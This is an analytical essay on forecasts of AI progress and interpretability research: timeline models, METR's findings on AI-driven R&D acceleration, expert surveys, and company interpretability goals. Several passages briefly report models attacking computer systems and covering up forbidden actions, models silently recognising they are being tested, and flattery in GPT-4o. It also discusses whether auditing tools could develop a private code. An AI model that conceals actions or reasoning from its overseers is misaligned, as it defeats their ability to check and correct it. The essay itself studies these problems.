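| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | spring 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, not 2 | 13 | September 2027 |
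| Uplift today is 1.04, not 2 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target matters much less here than in the horizon method. The weak input is the estimate of today's uplift. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is the bottom of the range in a METR study. METR thinks the study's results are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

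Staff surveys are poor evidence. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting that they were about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

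The forecasters reply that a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the growth rate. But the two surveys behind that rate had different respondents, and one reports the median answer from 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the other reports a geometric mean. Kokotajlo partly allows for this by using five months instead of the roughly three and a half implied by the surveys.

The group also extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of the leading companies in his sample, which excludes Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate by May 2026. To turn this trend into a date, the forecasters still have to guess how much a company will be earning when it has an automated coder.

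Estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue give similar dates, which gives Kokotajlo some confidence. He also compares actual events with the AI 2027 scenario. They have moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs and ran them through the same model of how computing power and research turn into capability. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured dates they already believed, though they tried not to look at results first. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift figures. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the original AI 2027 forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did. It quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said "Actually making it work"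 was what held coding agents back.

Even members of the group give late dates substantial probability. The model gave Brendan Halstead an estimate of 70% for an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that the wait is longer than eight years.

### Research that speeds itself up

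The doubling time stays constant only if AI companies keep improving their models at the same pace. If AI does more and more of the research, the pace should rise. Going from 16 hours to a work-year takes seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total drops to 21 months, and if each takes 10% longer, it rises to 38. The trend is so short that these paths are hard to tell apart.

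The best evidence that the pace is rising comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The public version of their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought most of the current acceleration probably came from using AI in research. It saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

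Many people, including Lifland, shortened their forecasts after this report. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors go faster. The remaining evidence has more than one explanation. The acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam argues that Anthropic may partly have been catching up, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis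 Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration. METR also warned that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

There is also a general reason to expect the feedback to be weak, because faster coding speeds up only part of the work. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, using the code output the company reported in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One of his readers argued that if half of a researcher's time goes on something other than coding, and every result needs both, output can at most double, even if writing code takes no time. Another reader said that AI lets his team test more product ideas, but that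 they find good ones about as often as before.

A summer experiment by METR is consistent with that. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had been optimising for two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. People had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%. So the best models were roughly as cost-effective as a person on small improvements and less cost-effective on larger ones.

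The limit of double speed no longer applies once AI also helps with the other half of the job, which seems to be starting. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. If that difference persists, the feedback will strengthen capability research first.

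OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, fifteen months from now. This is a target rather than a forecast, but the company said it had met its previous goal on time. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September post, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. This is consistent with the announcement, because the intern was only meant to work under human direction. The planned researcher would also be supervised, so OpenAI could announce it in March 2028 while people still have to step in to complete most of its longer projects.

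### Computing power, and the world outside the company

Capability has grown alongside computing power, which can't keep multiplying at the present rate once it reaches the limit of what investors will fund or electricity grids can supply. This is the most solid argument for a long window, but a slowdown would take time to affect the forecasts. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven after two years, going from 16 hours to a work-year takes 31 months instead of 28, because six of the seven doublings are already over. Starting from 3.1 hours, it would take 47 months instead of 37. A slowdown in the late 2020s therefore gives little extra time to anyone who needs interpretability by 2028, and mainly lengthens forecasts that are already long.

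Halstead expects companies to invest more in the near term than the model assumes. But the group now forecasts somewhat slower progress after the automated coder than it used to, because it accounts for developers having to train a new model to benefit from better methods.

Testing and adoption delay some deadlines much more than others. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that American companies won't hand over control just because a model sets a record on METR's chart. That reluctance could add many years if the trigger is AI doing most of the economy's work, but it adds little if the trigger is automated AI research, because the developer is also the customer. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices by October, 62% more than in September, and more than two-thirds of researchers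 were running at least four agents at once.

### Buying time

The AI Futures Project's dates all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Companies and governments could choose otherwise.

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Dario Amodei proposed one way to lengthen the window. Export controls on advanced chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and they could use part of that lead to understand their models before building the most powerful ones. This works only if the lead exists and the leaders actually wait. The AI Futures Project's August update puts the present lead at about seven months, so American companies could pause for roughly that long if they stopped today and gave up their entire lead.

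By September 2026 Amodei was asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him. He hoped to gain an extra year or two. On the fast path to a work-year at 50% success, 20 months remain. Developers would have to cut the pace of progress by a bit over a third to add one year, and by more than half to add two. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held across the industry, cuts of that size would roughly undo the past year's acceleration. The same cut adds twice as much time on the slow path, where 41 months remain, so a given slowdown adds less time when the deadline is closer.

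OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The effect looks small so far. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 18 November, eleven weeks after the original GPT-6 Astra, which suggests the interruption added weeks at most.

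Holding back a release also doesn't delay automated AI research, which a company does internally with unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It finished the last one in September or October, around the time of Amodei's call or after it.

A real slowdown would have to show up in internal measurements, and companies keep most of those private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's report, saying the details could show others how to go faster. He says Anthropic will also host outside evaluators as part of its commitment to pace development. Unless every leading company hosts such evaluators, outsiders could not tell whether a promised extra year was being added.

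## What surveys and forecasting panels ask and answer

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the judgement of a few people. A survey can draw on thousands, so no single person's theory determines the result. But no known survey, expert panel or prediction market has included a question about when interpretability will be needed or good enough.

Saeri and colleagues came fairly close to asking when AI must be interpretable when they had 272 experts rate 24 risks, including "lack of transparency or interpretability". On average, the experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030, even with practical precautions in place. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That chance is high for a problem that sounds technical, but a few very worried experts can raise an average a lot. It also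 doesn't give a deadline, because people who agree on the 5% can disagree about how much risk is too much.

### The "true reasons" question

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. It had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, but this one added a question about interpretability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the wording and the results.

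The question was whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" would be able to find out the "true reasons" for a system's choices. Reasons counted as true if the AI correctly explained its internal decision-making in a way people could understand, whether or not the choice was right.

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 26% |
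| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 5% |

About six in ten respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the average probability is about 36%, so researchers were pessimistic but did not rule it out. The paper prints the range for "even odds" as 20%, evidently a slip for the 40–60% it uses elsewhere.

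The survey question concerns one kind of interpretability, an AI that explains itself to its users. It doesn't cover whether anyone will need the true reasons by 2028, or what would go wrong without them. If researchers learned to detect lies reliably from a model's internal activity, but the model's own account of itself stayed as unreliable as before, the right answer would arguably still be no, despite the great progress. A model might also truthfully explain every choice its users ask about and still have an aim that none of those choices has revealed. The question is therefore much more relevant to a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her than to a company trying to rule out hidden aims in an AI that does its research.

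The wording also doesn't specify how often the explanation has to be correct. One respondent may have assumed it must be correct for most everyday choices and another for every choice, so they could agree about the technology and still answer differently. For the same reason, people may still disagree in 2028 about who was right.

About 650 of the respondents also estimated the chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". Their median answer was "even chance". This is the survey's closest equivalent to a readiness date, although a single trustworthy system would be enough to meet it. The rise from "unlikely" in 2028 to "even chance" in 2043 is therefore partly due to an easier question, and the prospect of fifteen more years of research seems to have made respondents only a little more confident.

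In a third item, respondents estimated when AI could explain a machine's moves in any computer game "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". This item isn't much use here because an explanation could pass that test by sounding right, and language models could already produce convincing explanations of wrong answers.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It probably repeated the "true reasons" question, because its methods *FAQ* says it uses almost identical questions every time. But the accounts in Portfolio and in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, don't mention the question. A second set of answers would show whether researchers thought interpretability was catching up.

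### How the wording changes the date

The best-known dates from these surveys are for *high-level machine intelligence*, which means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They estimate when such machines will become feasible, which may be years before anyone adopts them.

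AI Impacts asks half its respondents how likely an event is by given years (the *fixed-years* form) and the other half by what year the event will reach given probabilities (the *fixed-probabilities* form). It then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves.

The surveys assign the two forms at random, so both halves should give about the same date. In 2023 their dates were 17 years apart. People who filled in years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while people who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The 2047 date that newspapers quoted is a blend of the two. The same pattern had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps people who see "10 years" on a form hesitate to write a large probability beside it.

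The "true reasons" question also named a year. If naming a year had the same effect here, asking how many years interpretability would take would have made researchers seem more hopeful about it.

The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. Another group of respondents estimated the date of *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so the even-odds date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it has been decades later in every edition. The figures for the latest edition come from Portfolio, and those for earlier editions come from Grace and colleagues.

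| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before dating full automation, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and had thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

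The survey gives several possible deadlines, so it is hard to say whether the researchers expect explanations they can trust to arrive in time. If the explanations are ready in 2043 and the deadline is 2047, the margin is four years. But the 2043 date comes from a question that named the year, and the machine intelligence question in the same form gives 2057, which makes the margin fourteen years. The other form gives 2040, which would make the explanations three years late. The date for occupations, 2116, would make them 73 years early.

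A single date from these surveys is therefore weak evidence. Changes between editions are better evidence because AI Impacts keeps the wording nearly constant. Both dates have moved much earlier since 2022.

### A panel that has to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how each person's views change. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel about AGI. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. The median year for AGI's arrival was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median probability of that was 80% in each group.

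The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date therefore depends on which of these jobs takes longest to automate. The system also has to be commercially available, so an AI that a company keeps for its own research wouldn't count, however capable it was. AI could take over AI research many years before any system met this definition, so anyone who sets the deadline at automated research can't use the 2050 date.

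The panel predicted when more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists, not when AGI will exist. Counting votes can settle that question, but the members might agree years after AGI arrives, or before it does.

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to choose "rapid progress" has predicted a vote, not given rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found this kind of error, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

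Without assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Interpolating linearly between their figures for 2050 and 2065 puts the 50% date at about 2057. On the same basis, the superforecasters give it a 40% chance by 2047, so their 50% date is also later than the published median.

Anyone worried about being late may care more about the early part of the distribution. A 25% chance of AGI overall is equivalent to a chance of about 31% conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 (0.25 ÷ 0.8). A straight line between the experts' figures for 2039 and 2050 reaches 31% in about 2042. The experts' 2050 is therefore about eight years too late for someone who will accept only a 25% risk of missing the deadline, though it is still about seven years before the overall chance reaches 50%.

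### Open forecasts and a quick poll

Metaculus is a forecasting website where people can post predictions and update them as often as they like. The median date on its question about the "first general AI system" was 2039 in 2023, and Grace and colleagues report that it had dropped to 2031 by 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032, slightly later, although most other forecasts had moved earlier over that year. The same list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI".

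The most recent poll is much smaller. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian news site Playtech. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. By that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median falls early in the three-to-five-year range, around the end of 2029.

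That is almost 28 years before the date by which the institute's experts imply even odds. The two groups may well differ in outlook, but the definition probably explains much of the gap. A fifth of any expert panel would be unlikely to say that today's AI already outperforms top professionals in every desk job.

Cybernews also asked about AI that helps build a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human involvement. This is close to automated AI research, the nearest trigger that AI hasn't clearly reached. Of the respondents, 26.2% said the ability already existed and 21.4% expected it within two years. Another 35% said three to 25 years, a range too wide to be of much use. With 103 answers, chance alone could move any of these shares by up to about ten percentage points, even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers.

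### Who answers

A survey's results can depend on who answers as much as on what it asks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, based on a poll from 2012 and 2013. But only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The largest group was 72 people who had attended a conference on AGI, and they were also the most willing to take part. Researchers who choose to work on general intelligence probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the AGI groups in that poll did give the earliest dates.

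AI Impacts' newer surveys probably have the opposite problem. They find respondents through published papers, but staff at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues the surveys use. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it under-represents these staff as a result. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among those who didn't answer. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to answer. Respondents who had studied for a first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence eleven years earlier than the rest.

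Company staff may well expect faster progress too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than those from the leading companies. Both differences suggest that a more representative survey would give earlier dates.

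Surveying people at AI companies might not give more accurate forecasts than surveying academics. Company employees see unpublished results, but they also work among colleagues who believe in fast progress, and many of them gain financially if investors believe in it. Academics have less to gain from hype, but they know less about the newest models.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts defends the 2023 rate as normal for a survey of this size, which seems right, but the results can still mislead if the people who didn't answer hold different views. Suppose those who answered give machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, and the other 85% would have given it 40%. The average for everyone contacted would then be 41.5%.

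AI Impacts has done more than most to limit the bias that arises when people's opinions affect whether they respond. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little chance to opt in or out because of their views on danger. It offered $50 to everyone who took part, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate substantially. It also compared 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't, using public information such as their region and citations. That comparison can't show what the people who didn't answer believed, but it makes it less likely that the sample was very lopsided.

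Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machine intelligence would arrive. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also means that most respondents gave a date for something they hadn't thought about deeply, in a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). More effort should make the answers more coherent, but not necessarily closer together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

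None of these respondents loses much by being wrong. AI Impacts pays people for completing the survey, whatever they answer, and nobody can score a forecast for 2047 until it is too late to use the result. The institute includes superforecasters partly for this reason, since their past forecasts have been scored. But those forecasts were mostly about geopolitics and covered periods of a few years. It is unknown whether the skill carries over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

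### How good the forecasts have been

People have polled experts about human-level AI since 1972, when most of the audience at a London lecture series reasonably thought it was at least 50 years away. Later polls are harder to judge, partly because their questions are about different things.

Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 to 2050 is close to the 2042 from AI Impacts' latest survey, but it was for a less demanding milestone. Their definition required machines to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* explains that AI Impacts started with that definition and made it stricter, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Expectations have therefore moved further than the dates suggest, although the AGI enthusiasts in the older poll account for some of the similarity.

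Under the same definition, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey in late 2019 also gave a 50% chance by 2060. Among people in that survey who had also answered in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change could easily have been chance. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the date moved 13 years earlier in the next survey and another five years earlier in the one after that.

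Forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise an estimate should revise it now. Two large revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers were slow to take in the evidence, and that the next survey may give an earlier date again. But two revisions are a small sample, and respondents in the 2019 follow-up had moved to later dates.

The answers are also inconsistent. Of the 18 individual tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2023 survey, even though the forecast date for AI doing every task had moved 14 years earlier. One explanation is that respondents base the date for every task on an overall impression of how fast the field is moving, and never check it against particular tasks.

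Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judges the 2016 respondents more favorably and credits them with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did. He has a point, because they took large advances seriously well before most people had heard of language models. But this is much stronger evidence that researchers can see big changes coming than it is for any particular year. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

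The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys provide the best recent test of expert forecasts. In its fourth round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Then, in the spring 2026 round, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, so within three weeks a model had nearly reached the level the median expert expected after eight months.

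Their longer forecast looks even worse. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. To match the forecasts, the horizon would double about every seven months as it grew from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, in line with METR's slower trend, and then only about once every two and a half years to reach eight hours in 2030. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, the usual formula gives eight hours by about October 2026 at the fast rate and early 2027 at the slow one. METR's chart had no newer model by September, so the 2030 forecast has not yet failed, but it would need an abrupt slowdown to come true.

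Perhaps the experts did expect one, but more likely they answered the two questions separately and never worked out what the answers implied together. The two medians may also belong to different people. Either way, the result is a reason to move their dates for software milestones earlier, including automated AI research, and a weaker reason to move their date for AGI. AI performs far worse on real work than on METR's tasks, so an expert could badly underestimate progress on a benchmark and still be right about how long AI will take to master every desk job.

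## When interpretability research will deliver

Almost all of these dates are for when interpretability will be needed, and estimates of when it will be ready are much rarer. The best known is from Amodei's April 2025 essay, where he wrote that he would "bet strongly" that on its current path interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between April 2030 and April 2035. He added that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

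The bet is a forecast about the whole field, whereas the 2027 date is a target that one company, Anthropic, set itself. The bet describes something like a medical scan, with a high chance of finding many kinds of fault in a leading model, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards. The target covers only "most" problems and doesn't specify which models. A company can sensibly adopt a goal that it has a one-in-three chance of meeting, so the target shows what Anthropic wanted but is weak evidence of what it expected. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the start of the year, four weeks from now, or the end of it, almost thirteen months away.

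Amodei's bet is also vague, because "strongly" doesn't specify a probability. If it means 80%, he leaves a one-in-five chance that the scan takes more than ten years or never works.

### The evidence behind the bet

Amodei's evidence includes the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion or more. He gives no growth rate for this count. Reaching a billion would take about five doublings, or five years if the count doubled every year and ten if it doubled every two years. That happens to match Amodei's range, but he doesn't make this calculation. He does say that a year earlier nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model. A jump like that shows that a new method works, but it is a poor guide to how fast the count will grow afterwards.

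The feature count is also a doubtful measure of progress. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the features came from the model's middle layer, so they describe only one stage of its computation. To predict whether a model will lie, people also have to know how features work together in circuits. Researchers had made less progress on this, having traced only a few circuits by hand out of the millions Amodei expected. If each circuit took one person a working day, 100 people would need about 40 years to trace a million. His forecast therefore depends on automating the work, which Anthropic was still trying to do.

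Anthropic had also tried its tools on a task closer to checking a new model for problems. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its instructions, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is the best evidence in the essay because it tests whether the tools help anyone find a problem. But the blue teams knew there was something to find, which nobody knows about a new model. Amodei also doesn't say how much the tools contributed, or whether the teams that used them did better than those that didn't.

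All this makes it fairly believable that the scan is possible, but gives much less reason to expect it by 2035 and almost none to expect it by 2030.

### What became of the 2027 goal

Anthropic is not known to have said since then whether it still expects to meet the 2027 goal. In January 2026 Amodei claimed "a great deal of progress" in looking inside models, in a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood quotes, but the work could still be behind schedule.

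The company's formal commitments are more informative and less ambitious. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a commitment from February, with a target date of 1 October, to use interpretability in its checks on new models in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". To meet that standard, the tools only have to reveal something that behavioral tests missed. Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts of the goal that involved interpretability and high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the techniques to a new leading model might take until after the model's release.

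This goal could have been a step towards the 2027 one, but Anthropic retired it on 19 October. The company reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. It did not say whether that evidence had added anything to the behavioural tests. It also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

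Anthropic has not replaced the goal so far. It says it is reconsidering which alignment goals work best, and the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), which omits some material, has no dated goal for interpretability. The roadmap also says AI could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, one of the main capabilities that would trigger the need for interpretability, as soon as early 2027.

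Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so by June 2028 at the latest, counting from December 2026. The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of past misbehaviour. It also does some basic research on how models think.

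Lindsey's reasons for the change are mostly about present needs rather than doubts that full understanding will arrive in time. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team also worries that models' written reasoning will become less revealing. The change will probably bring monitoring and investigation tools sooner, because more people are working on them, but delay the full scan, unless enough of these smaller tools together amount to one.

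### Forecasts without dates

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help to solve directly. The team chose problems that suited its skills and used experiments to measure progress. It had already published negative results from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in March 2025, a month before Amodei cited the 30 million features, which came from the same kind of tool. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That project tackled one problem in one model and didn't need a map of the whole network.

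Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious programme. Neither he nor the DeepMind team is known to have given a date for their plans. A pragmatic team hardly needs one, because it can be useful every year without ever finishing. The lack of a date matters more for the ambitious programme, which has an end point.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, comes closer to a forecast. In its *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho calls the timeline "uncertain" and says success isn't guaranteed, but he believes researchers can build the tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. He predicts the order of these two events without giving a date for either. He would be right if the tools came in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030, or if both came thirty years later, so his prediction can't be proven wrong before superintelligence arrives.

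His reasons concern whether the problem can be solved. Biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can record any part of a network and repeat any experiment as often as they can afford. Networks also seem to organise what they learn in ways people can recognise. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Ho also guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so a modest amount of money could multiply the size of the field.

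These are good reasons to think progress could be fast, but they don't show how fast. Ho lists several basic problems that still need breakthroughs, including how to connect what a model represents with what it computes, and how to find circuits at scale. Goodfire benefits if others share Ho's optimism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks about buying the company or working with it. Amodei has a commercial interest too. His essay says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to win customers who need explanations.

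Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who likes the field, wrote a short paper for "Interpretability: the next 5 years", an August 2025 meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. The paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), gives no date for when the research will deliver. Potts rejects the idea that networks are too complex to understand, partly because people designed and built them. But he thinks interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer yet. His example is the extreme flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. People noticed it in the model's behaviour, found the cause by ordinary analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability tools played no part.

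Potts then says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise. This plan is sensible if the tests keep working until the interpretability tools are ready, but Potts doesn't predict when the tests will fail or when the tools will be ready.

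### What the tools could do in 2026

The success story Potts was missing may have appeared a year after he wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the numbers. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activity, and an auditor can read it.

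Nothing in this training rewards honesty or clarity, so in principle the two copies could learn a private code. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models they tried. For example, a description might mention a user's occupation that the model could have inferred from the conversation. The researchers also checked their main examples with other methods.

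Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. The descriptions helped to explain some worrying behaviour and revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested without stating this in its output. A tester can't learn this from the output alone, so in at least one audit the tools seem to have met the standard that Anthropic set itself for October. But without an answer key for Opus 4.6, nobody can count the cases the tool missed. When Donnelly's group made an answer key for a different model, none of their twelve methods reliably beat chance.

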